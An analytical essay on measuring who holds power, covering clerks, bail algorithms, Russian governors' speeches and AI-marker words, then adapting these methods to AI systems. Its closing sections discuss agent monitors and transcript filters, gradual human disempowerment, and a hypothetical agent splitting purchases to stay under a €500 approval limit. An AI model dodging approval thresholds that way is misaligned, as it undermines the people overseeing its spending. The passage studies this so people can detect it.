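*Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that justices pick their clerks before the term in which the clerks serve, which makes it easier to separate the clerks' politics from the justice's current mood. It measures the clerks' politics by their donations to candidates. An earlier version, *Do Law Clerks Influence Voting on the Supreme Court?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), estimated that a justice cast about 4 per cent more conservative votes in the term with their most conservative clerks than in the term with their most liberal ones. For a justice who would otherwise cast 35 conservative votes in a term, that is one or two more.

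The clerks' influence was modest overall but substantial in cases that were high-profile, legally significant or close. Bonica and colleagues take this as evidence that clerks persuade the justices rather than decide for them. If overworked justices had left decisions to their clerks, as in Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority, we would expect the clerks to have the most influence in minor cases.

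This reading is plausible, though the result for close cases has a simpler explanation. The same argument from a clerk is likely to change more votes when a justice is almost undecided than when her mind is made up. The donations also measure a clerk's general politics, not the advice given in a particular case, so this method would miss the influence of clerks who advised against their own politics or whose advice had nothing to do with politics.

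### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky is a rare case in which officials kept the same authority and information, and only the advice was new. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions there after June 2011.

Within a day of an arrest, a court officer telephones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision within minutes. The judge may release the defendant without requiring money, which Albright calls *lenient bail*, or set an amount the defendant must post. Since March 2011 the officers had used a checklist of 12 questions that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Officers could tell the judge the level but not the score.

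On 8 June 2011 a new law recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The checklist stayed the same.

Albright first used a difference-in-differences design, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants given lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, an increase of about 50 per cent. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she excluded those offences in case the change had altered the mix of defendants. She had less than three months of data from before the reform, which makes it hard to check for earlier trends, but there was no sign of one.

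The cut-off at 14 points seems to offer a simpler test, because a defendant with 13 points got a recommendation of lenient bail and one with 14 did not. After the reform, lenient bail was 12.7 points more common just below the cut-off. But two other things change there. The judge hears "moderate" instead of "high", and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rises from about 40 to 60 per cent between the two scores. The jump therefore combines three effects:

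jump after the reform = *R* + *L* + *F*,

where *R* is the effect of the recommendation, *L* the effect of the milder label and *F* the effect of the difference in felony records.

Before June 2011 there was no recommendation, but the label and the difference in records already existed, so the jump was *L* + *F*. Subtracting it from the later jump leaves *R*. Researchers call this a *differences-in-discontinuities* design. It works even if other things change at the cut-off, as long as their effects are the same in both periods. The table gives the jumps in lenient bail, in percentage points, including those at the lower cut-off between low and moderate risk.

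| Cut-off | Before June 2011 | After June 2011 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low to moderate risk (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The recommendation increased the share of cases granted lenient bail by an estimated 6.2 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail in 16 per cent of cases that scored 14 points, so this is an increase of about 40 per cent.

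The estimate is still too high if some judges had ignored the risk level before the reform. The law made the level a compulsory part of the call, whereas officers and judges had previously been free to skip it. If judges had considered it in only a share *ω* of cases, the earlier jump was *ωL* + *F*, and the difference between the periods becomes

*R* + (1 − *ω*)*L*.

Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate *ω*, the share of cases in which judges used the risk label before the reform. The label changes there but the recommendation does not, because low- and moderate-risk defendants got the same one. The label's effect at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, so judges had apparently been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. The recommendation's effect at the higher cut-off is therefore 6.2 − 0.2*L*, where *L* is the label's effect there. *L* cannot exceed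 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, unless a felony record made judges more lenient. This puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

These percentages apply to defendants near the upper cut-off, whereas the 50 per cent is an average for everyone at low or moderate risk. In *Who decides?*, a summary for general readers, McKay (2025) applies the 50 per cent to defendants just below the cut-off, but Albright's paper does not.

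The lower bound depends heavily on the figure of 80 per cent. If judges had used the risk level in only half of cases before June 2011, *L* could be as high as 13 points and the recommendation's effect could be zero. The 80 per cent comes from comparing two estimates, one of which is based on those few early months.

A second test makes such a low value of *R* unlikely. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so hearing the label should have given judges almost no new information. Yet the rate of lenient bail in this group rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66 per cent.

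About 90 per cent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting lenient bail to only about a third of them. Albright calculates that, to match what judges already did, the state would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. Kentucky's legislature instead set the cutoff at 14, and that choice changed judges' decisions even though the predictions did not change.

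### Information or protection from blame

An adviser can change a decision by giving the decision-maker new information. Albright's result is hard to explain this way, because most judges already had the risk level. She suggests instead that a recommendation protects a judge from blame.

Everyone can see a judge's mistake when she releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can see it when she jails someone who would have behaved. Suppose that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of offending or missing court if released, and that the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 10 units. Her expected loss from release is then 2. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and she counts that outcome as a loss of 3 units, so her expected loss from bail is 1.5 and she chooses it. If she can say that she followed the state's recommendation, the blame falls to, say,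 7 units. Her expected loss from release is then 1.4, so she chooses release, although her view of the defendant has not changed.

Shareholders may follow advisers for a similar reason. Daniel Gallagher, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called relying on a proxy advisory firm "a cheap litigation insurance policy". A fund that votes as ISS recommends can cite the recommendation in its defence if its clients sue.

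Albright's data fit the blame explanation but do not record why judges decided as they did. Some may have taken the law as a sign of how many people the state wanted in jail and deferred to that. Others may have followed the recommendation because it was easier than explaining a departure from it. A sharper test would compare judges about to face an election with those who are not, since blame should matter more to the first group.

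The explanations lead to different expectations about how long the influence lasts. An adviser who supplies information becomes less important as officials learn what the adviser knows. An official who wants protection may keep following advice she believes is wrong.

### What overrides reveal

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode an algorithm's recommendations in 18 per cent of cases. The judges overrode about 12 per cent of its recommendations for release and over half of its recommendations for detention.

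Although the judges rejected most recommendations to detain, the share of defendants released drops by nearly 14 points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention. As in Kentucky, this simple comparison probably overstates the effect of the recommendation itself, because the risk score that the judge sees changes at the same point. The drop still shows that the algorithm's output as a whole influenced the judges, so a high rejection rate alone is not evidence that advice had little influence.

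Angelova and colleagues also asked whether the overrides improved decisions. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest predicted risk. The difference in crimes and missed court dates then reflects skill at choosing whom to release, not leniency. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it from the near-random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release many more people than others.

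About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The rest did worse, and nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than a coin flip. The two groups overrode it about equally often, for similar defendants, so the override rate could not be used to tell judges who corrected the algorithm from those who only added errors. The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse ones were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a violent crime.

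The trial in Dane County seems to show the opposite. Showing the judge the recommendations did not make decisions measurably more accurate, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. The two studies covered different cities and tools, but they also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removes the effect of where the designer set the threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Both findings can hold, because an algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them.

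Mistakes in the advice provide another test, because they change the recommendation without changing the case. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines that officials had sometimes miscalculated. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, judges' sentences moved in the same direction. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline whose workers were more likely to override a score when the system had calculated it wrongly. People evidently catch some errors and are misled by others, so a researcher should count both.

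### Language models and an AI voting adviser

The algorithms in these bail studies are mostly short checklists. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same facts about each defendant and asked it to recommend cash bail or release. It was harsher than the judge and would have required unnecessary cash bail more often. No judge saw its recommendations, so the test measures how the model would have decided alone, not whether a judge would have followed it. Newer models might decide differently.

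An AI system has since taken over an adviser's role in shareholder voting. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, had cut ties with ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis. It would now rely solely on its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, and was the first large manager to do so. According to Virginia Business, the bank's memo on the change covered only the United States.

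JPMorgan's voting process still involves people, so it does not rely solely on Proxy IQ. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that analyses more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. Private Banker International adds that JPMorgan will also rely on its own stewardship team. These reports do not establish how often those people depart from Proxy IQ's recommendations.

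Researchers could compare how JPMorgan and managers that kept using ISS voted on the same proposals, before and after JPMorgan dropped it. If JPMorgan's votes moved away from ISS's recommendations while the others' did not, ISS had probably been influencing JPMorgan. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against proxy advisers complicates the comparison if some managers reacted to it more than others. The date of the change is also unclear, because JPMorgan had said earlier that it would stop using outside firms' recommendations.

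This comparison would measure only the influence that ISS lost. To measure the influence that Proxy IQ gained, JPMorgan would have to record how its portfolio managers intended to vote before they saw the platform's recommendation, or withhold the recommendation on a random selection of votes.

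## Whose words subordinates repeat

Subordinates' careers depend on pleasing the right person, so they have to act on their judgment of who has power. Informants who are only asked for their opinion lose nothing if they are wrong. Many subordinates also speak in public every year, so researchers can check whose language they adopt. Observers of the Soviet Union had less evidence, and inferred who was rising from how close officials stood to the leader at parades and funerals.

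### President Medvedev and Prime Minister Putin

When Vladimir Putin reached the limit of two consecutive terms as president of Russia in 2008, he became prime minister, and his protégé Dmitry Medvedev became president. The constitutional powers of the two offices stayed essentially the same, so Medvedev was formally senior. He directed foreign and security policy and could dismiss the cabinet. But Putin led the ruling party, and many of the most important officials owed him their jobs. Neither man said who would run for president in 2012 until 24 September 2011, when they announced that it would be Putin. Alexei Kudrin, the finance minister, said the news took him completely by surprise.

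Regional governors had good reason to guess correctly. The president appointed them, subject to approval by regional legislatures, so the next president would decide whether they kept their posts. Baturo and Mikhaylov therefore treated the governors as a panel of experts. They collected nearly all the addresses that governors gave to their legislatures between November 2008 and August 2012, 233 in total.

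The method works only if the two leaders use different words. In his 2009 address, Medvedev used "modernisation" 20 times, "freedom" and related words 13 times, "corruption" 11 times and "democracy" eight times. Putin used none of them. Baturo and Mikhaylov also compared the leaders' speeches and articles with those of other politicians, using Wordfish, a program that arranges texts along a line according to their vocabulary. The researcher then has to work out what the line represents. Medvedev came out as more liberal than Putin.

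For the governors they used another program, Wordscores, which needs two reference texts with known positions. They divided the addresses into four yearly rounds. In each round they placed an address by Medvedev at −1 and one by Putin at +1, leaving out the sections on foreign affairs. The scoring then has three steps:

1. For each word, calculate its share of all the words in Putin's text, *p*(P), and in Medvedev's, *p*(M).
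2. Give the word the score (*p*(P) − *p*(M)) / (*p*(P) + *p*(M)).
3. Average the scores of all the words in a governor's address, counting a word each time it occurs and skipping words that neither leader used.

A word that only Medvedev used scores −1, and one that both leaders used equally often scores 0. Skipping words that neither leader used keeps the names of local towns and factories from affecting the result.

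Suppose a governor's address contains 1,000 words that can be scored. Of these, 20 appear only in Medvedev's texts, 50 appear only in Putin's, and the other 930 appear equally often in both. The governor's score is (50 − 20)/1,000, or 0.03. Scores therefore stay near zero even when a governor clearly prefers one leader's vocabulary. The leaders' own texts scored only −0.388 and 0.388 in the 2012 round.

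In 2009 the average governor was almost exactly halfway between the leaders. The average seems to have moved slightly towards Medvedev in 2010, after he published a much-discussed article calling for economic and political modernisation, but from December 2010 it moved to Putin's side. The 2011 round ended on the day of the announcement, so the governors had begun to shift before the news. They moved further towards Putin in 2012, but that shift is less informative because the news was public by then.

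Baturo and Mikhaylov checked the result against a Moscow newspaper's monthly survey, in which experts rated politicians' influence from 1 to 10. Before the announcement, Putin averaged 9.42 and Medvedev 9.15. Medvedev scored higher in only two months, September 2009 and June 2010, and Putin's lead widened sharply in 2011. The agreement is reassuring, but the experts may have followed the governors' speeches, or both groups may have relied on the same news. Baturo and Mikhaylov give no measure of how closely the two trends match.

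Some of the movement may come from changes in the data. The 2009 round includes about 40 governors and the 2010 round about 65, after a new law made annual addresses compulsory. Medvedev also replaced or reappointed more than half of all governors during his term. The yearly averages therefore cover partly different people, and following the same governors from year to year would be a better test. The reference texts also change every year, so a governor who repeated the same speech could appear to move.

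Even a perfect score would measure whom the governors wanted to please. In early 2011, a governor might have thought that Medvedev was making the decisions and still have courted Putin, expecting him to be the next president.

### Flattery, fashion and leaders who agree

Officials may also praise a ruler out of fear, or because he is popular. Baturo and Khokhlov (2025), in *Personalization and Elite Rhetoric*, measured how much Russian governors referred to Putin in over 1,000 addresses between 2007 and 2023. References increased as his personal power grew, but unevenly. Governors mentioned him more after the arrest of prominent officials in their own regions, and also when his poll ratings were high. Economic growth and oil prices made no apparent difference.

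More praise is weak evidence that a ruler has gained power, since he may have been able to arrest officials all along and only recently started doing it. Praise can grow because each official tries to sound more loyal than the others, which scholars call *flattery inflation*. It can also strengthen a ruler by showing lower officials and the public what he expects of them. Baturo and Khokhlov try to avoid this circularity by studying arrests and poll ratings, which they argue do not depend on speeches. Their argument is more convincing for arrests than for poll ratings, because constant praise from officials could well make a ruler more popular.

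Once everyone praises the ruler, praise no longer identifies his supporters. At the Soviet Communist Party's 1927 congress, 187 delegates mentioned Stalin 282 times, and one of them still disagreed with him mildly. By 1939 speakers were calling his report a historical milestone, and a researcher could have learned little about their loyalties from such praise.

Governors may also copy words because they are fashionable. Many modelled their addresses on President Medvedev's, and "modernisation" was his slogan. Wordscores ignores word order and meaning, so a governor who criticised modernisation would still seem closer to Medvedev. Researchers could check whether the governors' budgets changed along with their vocabulary.

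If the two leaders use the same words, nearly every word scores about zero and all the governors look neutral, regardless of which leader they follow. There is no reference text for a power-holder who makes no speeches, such as a donor or a party chief.

### Words that language models favour

Language models also favour certain words, and researchers use these words to estimate how much published writing involved AI. The *excess-vocabulary* method compares how often such words appear with how often they would have appeared without AI. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) applied it to about 1.2 million open-access papers in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, using 379 marker words, from the rare "delves" to the common "these". They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency in 2018–2022, when few people used chatbots, and extended it to 2025 to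 estimate the word's frequency without AI.

Let *β* be the share of papers written with AI help, and *q* the share of all papers that contain the word. Let *p*(H) and *p*(AI) be the shares that contain it among papers written without and with AI. Then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*p*(H) + *βp*(AI), so *β* = (*q* − *p*(H)) / (*p*(AI) − *p*(H)).

Nobody knows *p*(AI), but it cannot exceed 1, so *β* is at least (*q* − *p*(H)) / (1 − *p*(H)). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, compared with an expected 33 per cent, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent, of abstracts involved AI. To get closer to the true figure, Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained any word from a larger set, since almost every AI-assisted paper contains at least one.

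By this method, 89 per cent of the papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI assistance. A paper counts even if AI helped with only one part of it. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68 per cent for discussion sections and 32 per cent for methods sections. For 2025 as a whole, the share of papers with signs of AI assistance ranged from 28 per cent in the United Kingdom to 85 per cent in South Korea.

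Earlier estimates were much lower. Andrew Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that about 730,000 more papers than expected contained at least two of eight marker words in 2024, or just over 12 per cent of the world's output. The use of colour names, which served as a control, did not change significantly. But this method misses AI-assisted papers that lack the marker words and those that would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 52 per cent of full papers in 2024 were AI-assisted, though their figure covers only biomedicine.

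The method's weakest part is the counterfactual, because people can pick up the vocabulary without using AI. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), found that many words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release. Some speakers may have read from AI-written scripts, but others had probably picked up the words.

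A small error in the counterfactual can change the estimate a lot. With the word set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 95 per cent of papers in 2025 contained a marker word, against an expected share of about 84 per cent, which gives an estimate of 68 per cent. If people had also adopted the words without using AI, and the expected share were 90 per cent, the estimate would fall to 50 per cent. A simulation recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it kept human vocabulary constant, so it did not test the effect of such a change. Some writers also avoid well-known AI words, which lowers the estimate. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70 per cent of respondents said they used AI for writing assistance, which makes the high figures plausible.

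### Official documents and parliaments

Estimates for official texts are much lower and come mostly from other methods. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on old parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them, then applied it to written statements in the British parliament and motions in the Swedish one.

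| Texts | Measure | Before chatbots | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government sources | Average share of text flagged | Near 0 (2021) | 5% (2026) |
| Chinese government sources | Average share of text flagged | Near 0 (2021) | 7% (2026) |
| British written statements | Whole text flagged | 0.1% (2021) | 2.1% (2026) |
| British written statements | At least one paragraph flagged | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (2026) |
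| Swedish motions | Whole text flagged | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Swedish motions | At least one paragraph flagged | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The figures from before chatbots are almost certainly false positives, so about 13 of the 15.5 points for British paragraphs reflect a real change. Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for mentions of AI assistance and found none. Their classifier was trained on output from only two companies' models, so it may miss text from other companies' models.

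In the American sources, Atkinson and O'Bryan found the strongest signal in an Army journal and none in the news releases of the White House science office. The sample included only five of those releases from 2026, so the null result means little. In China, the signal was strongest in documents from the internet regulator, which writes many of the country's AI rules. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that the signal may reflect how bureaucracies produce documents rather than what senior policymakers do. A grant from Pangram partly funded the study.

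Press releases show a similar rise. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that the AI-assisted share of United Nations press releases grew from 3.1 per cent in early 2023 to 13.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2024. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracks em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots, in 146,239 press releases from the US Congress. Em dash use stayed flat through 2024 and rose in 2025. About three-quarters of the offices with enough releases to compare used them more after ChatGPT's launch than before, but the typical increase was only one dash per 28,000 characters.

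The evidence on speeches is thinner. A British MP told PoliticsHome that ChatGPT tends to open speeches with "I rise to speak". The site found 601 uses of the phrase in the parliamentary record so far in 2025, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same months of 2023. The 2024 figure is a poor baseline, because a general election closed Parliament for over a month. TecScience's *ChatGPT in Mexican Congress* reports growing signs of AI writing in Mexican legislators' speeches since September 2024. A newly elected Congress took its seats that month, so some of the change may come from different speakers.

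### Why shared wording does not show control

A governor who repeated Medvedev's "freedom" was using a political term, and he knew that the president's staff might notice. AI marker words such as "delves" commit the writer to no policy, and officials don't use them to please a chatbot. The same marker words will appear whether an official chooses a position and has AI write it up or asks AI for a position and signs the result. An official who takes a chatbot's advice but writes it up herself may leave no trace of it in the wording.

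*ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) shows that speeches can share wording but take different positions. ChatGPT wrote speeches for Marine Le Pen of the French far right, President Emmanuel Macron and Elly Schlein, who leads Italy's main centre-left party. Out of the model's habit, all three speeches spoke of building a certain kind of Europe, but Le Pen's was anti-European and the other two were pro-European.

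The wording also rarely identifies a single AI system. Both chambers of the US Congress allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If these models all tend to produce similar words, a rise in those words cannot show which company's model an office relies on.

To test for influence on positions, researchers have to measure what a text recommends separately from how it is written. Suppose that a chatbot disagrees with the published positions of a group of town councils on 20 transport proposals, and some of the councils then start using it. Readers who do not know which councils use the chatbot code each council's later statements as for or against each proposal, working from plain summaries that remove the chatbot's style. If the councils that use the chatbot adopt its position on eight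 of the 20 proposals on average, and similar councils without it do so on two, the chatbot probably changed about six positions per council.

This comparison is most reliable if researchers randomly assign the chatbot to councils, or if they compare positions before and after a change of model version that no council chose. Researchers should also check votes and budgets, because a council can publish a statement drafted by AI and then ignore it.

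## Which methods can be used on AI systems

Several of the methods track surnames, careers or salaries, which AI systems don't have, so using them on AI requires a substitute. However, a researcher can give the same system the same case again with one fact or instruction changed and compare the answers, which would have been impossible with a historical figure such as Cosimo de' Medici. This test shows only what the system recommends, not what people then do.

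| Method | What it would need | What already exists | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking who has power | Staff who notice when a system shapes their choices | Staff polls about productivity | Influence that nobody notices |
| Counting whose wishes prevail | People's choices, written down before they see the system's | Few such records | Options that the system never proposes |
| Reform tests | A dated rule that gives decisions back to people | EU oversight duties from December 2027 | Decisions that the rule does not cover |
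| Cut-offs | A score that triggers a recommendation | Studies of bail and shareholder votes | Cases far from the cut-off |
| Family continuity | Dates of changes in management, supplier and model | Public contract records | The same model under another supplier's name |
| Revenue and force | Payment records, access rights, shutdown rights | Company logs, mostly private | Power that rests on persuasion |
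| Removal | A surprise outage or change of version | Studies of ChatGPT outages and Italy's ban | Habits that outlast the system |
| Influence of advisers | Advice withheld at random | A trial with a judge in Wisconsin | Advice that people remember and reuse |
| Subordinates' language | Words that people seldom used before | Estimates for papers and parliaments | Positions, as opposed to wording |

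Cut-offs and removals need the least adaptation, as the studies of bail scores and ChatGPT outages show. Asking well-placed people, as Hunter did in Atlanta, looks much less promising. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees of the AI company Anthropic rated themselves about 12 times as productive with its most capable internal model as without AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the company's pace of progress at only about twice what it had been. METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain in one person's productivity need not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

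In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of another Anthropic staff survey, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Those surveys did not cover who makes the decisions. That question is probably harder to answer, because people who adopt a system's suggestion may later remember it as their own idea.

Counting whose wishes prevail again depends on people recording their choice first, but researchers can easily reconstruct what the system would recommend. Its answers vary from one run to the next, so Park put each question to a model 50 times and recorded how often it chose each option. The option that a system recommends in more than half of the runs can then count as its "wish". Because nobody can run a version again once its supplier retires it, researchers need to store the answers at the time or use an *open-weight*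 model, whose files anyone can download and keep.

### A new duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including scoring people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign the oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

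This is a usable reform test because it gives an overseer formal power over certain decisions from a known date. The delay also leaves time to record a baseline. For a bank that uses AI to assess loans, the baseline should include the override rate, the time staff spend on each application, and the approval rate for each type of applicant. Recording should start well before December 2027 because banks will change their procedures in advance. Some may already have changed them for the original deadline, and researchers should note when they did.

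The Act also allows a comparison within the same bank, because its high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If overrides rise for loans but not for fraud alerts, the duty probably caused the rise. The estimate would be too low if training for one task made staff more careful at the other. Comparing exempt systems with covered ones is less reliable. As adopted in 2024, the Act largely exempted systems already on the market until their design changed significantly, and suppliers can influence which systems are exempt by rushing products out before the deadline.

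Suppose that staff override 3 per cent of an AI system's loan recommendations both before and after a duty to review them starts. If the logs show that staff still open only one file in ten, they are not complying with the duty, and the unchanged override rate is little evidence of who would prevail if they did review the files.

Suppose staff used to open 10 per cent of files and now open 90 per cent. They used to reject 30 per cent of the recommendations they examined, and now reject 3.3 per cent. Perhaps they had always picked out the doubtful cases, and the extra reading found nothing wrong. Or they may now open nearly every file and approve it out of habit.

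When bank staff accept most of an AI system's recommendations, the bank can check whether they are examining the files by mixing in invented applications with deliberately wrong recommendations. Staff who catch 36 of 40 are evidently examining the files and agreeing with most of the recommendations, while staff who catch ten are mostly just signing. Planted errors only test whether staff notice clear mistakes. A system that is slightly too harsh on self-employed applicants may never make a decision that an overseer would call wrong.

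An unchanged pattern could also mean that somebody offset the reform, as the landowners do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, even if the system itself did nothing. The bank's managers save money when oversight is quick, so they might appoint qualified overseers but give each one 200 applications a day, which leaves about two minutes per application. Researchers should therefore track caseloads along with decisions.

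Even a large rise in overrides would be evidence only about the uses on the Act's list. The list does not include a chief executive asking a chatbot which division to close, and that choice may matter more than thousands of loan decisions.

### Suppliers that outlast governments

AI systems have no heirs, so the nearest equivalent of a political dynasty is a supplier or model that stays in place after the people who chose it leave. Public contract records often give the dates, but a surviving contract is weak evidence of power, since a new mayor will usually also keep the existing telephone company, which has little influence over policy. A test for power also has to check whether decisions stay the same after those people leave.

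Suppose some cities use an AI system to rank planning applications and similar cities do not. When a mayor from another party takes over, the approval rate for large housing projects moves by an average of 12 percentage points in cities without the system and four in cities with it. This would suggest that the system cut a new mayor's influence by two-thirds, unless new mayors already had less influence in the cities that bought it. That could be the case, because cities with cautious planning departments may be more likely to buy such a system. Researchers would have to check how far new mayors moved approvals in both groups before any city bought the system. They could also limit the comparison to close elections.

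Even a convincing result would leave open who benefits from the continuity. The supplier may have built its own priorities into the system. Officials may like the system because it protects the old policy from the new mayor. Or the previous mayor's instructions may still be in place because nobody has rewritten them, in which case the former mayor is still shaping decisions, much as Soeharto's appointees did after his fall. A dated record of every change to the instructions would help distinguish these cases. If approvals shift as soon as the new mayor's staff rewrite the instructions, the old ones were causing the continuity.

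Contractors' names can mislead, as family names can. A city may change contractors and get the same underlying model, or keep its contractor while the model changes. Researchers can detect this by giving each system the same test cases, but they need to know how often unrelated systems agree, because any two competent systems agree on easy cases. If unrelated systems usually agree on 85 of 100 cases, a system that matches the old one on 90 is only a third of the way from that baseline to full agreement. That would be modest evidence that the city has kept the old model.

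### Spending limits and the off switch

The armed groups in eastern Congo raised money, spent it without permission and punished people who refused to pay. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can do some of this if it holds *credentials*, the passwords and keys to accounts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. To do that, a company needs to record what each agent may spend without approval, what it spends and who can change the limit.

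A limit also creates a cut-off. Suppose an agent may spend up to €500 without a person's approval. Its log shows 200 purchases between €400 and €450, 300 between €450 and €500, and only 60 between €500 and €550. Purchases seem to bunch just below the limit, as if the agent were splitting large orders.

Sellers also often charge €499, and the staff may have told the agent to stay under the limit. A department with a limit of €1,000 can serve as a comparison. If sellers' prices cause the bunching, it will appear just below €500 in both departments. If the agent or its users are avoiding approval, the bunching in the second department will appear just below €1,000.

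The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by Anthropic of how its own agents work. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, stopped of its own accord, 12 per cent of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11 per cent were to get approval. This suggests that people still control some of the access agents need. But an agent has no reason to stop and ask for a password it already has, so these figures don't cover what agents do with the access they have.

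Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The waiting shows that people could intervene but, like the minister's 95 signatures, it does not show how often they change anything.

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. The block rate could be this low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor was lenient.

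A separate system reviews what the agents have already done. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. This filter has the power that Bachrach and Baratz described, because it determines which matters come up for decision. To measure that power, Anthropic could show people a random sample of the transcripts the filter screened out and count how many they would have wanted to see.

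Punishment is harder to use as evidence of an AI system's power. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for a November 2026 report, and five had dismissed employees who refused to use AI, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026). Because the employers did the punishing, the dismissals are evidence of their power, not the software's. Still, the dismissals mean that a researcher can learn very little from an employee's agreement to use the system.

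### Indicators that already exist

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tried to seize it. Once institutions no longer need human work, they have less reason to serve human interests. Elections and parliaments might survive while politicians increasingly relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including unsupervised AI spending, AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation.

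These measures are proposals, and some are much closer to usable than others. Spending can be counted, but measuring the share of decisions that AI "mainly" makes requires working out what the managers would have done without it, which is the problem that all the methods here try to solve. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems lack external reference points, so nobody knows what value would count as normal. Labour's share of American national income is an exception because it has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A sharp fall would be easy to see, but it would only show a change in who earns the money, not in who makes the decisions.

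Individual conversations are another source of data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. The study looked for situations in which the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user, or take over actions that depend on the user's values. An example of the last is a user who repeatedly asks for romantic messages and sends them word for word.

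Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

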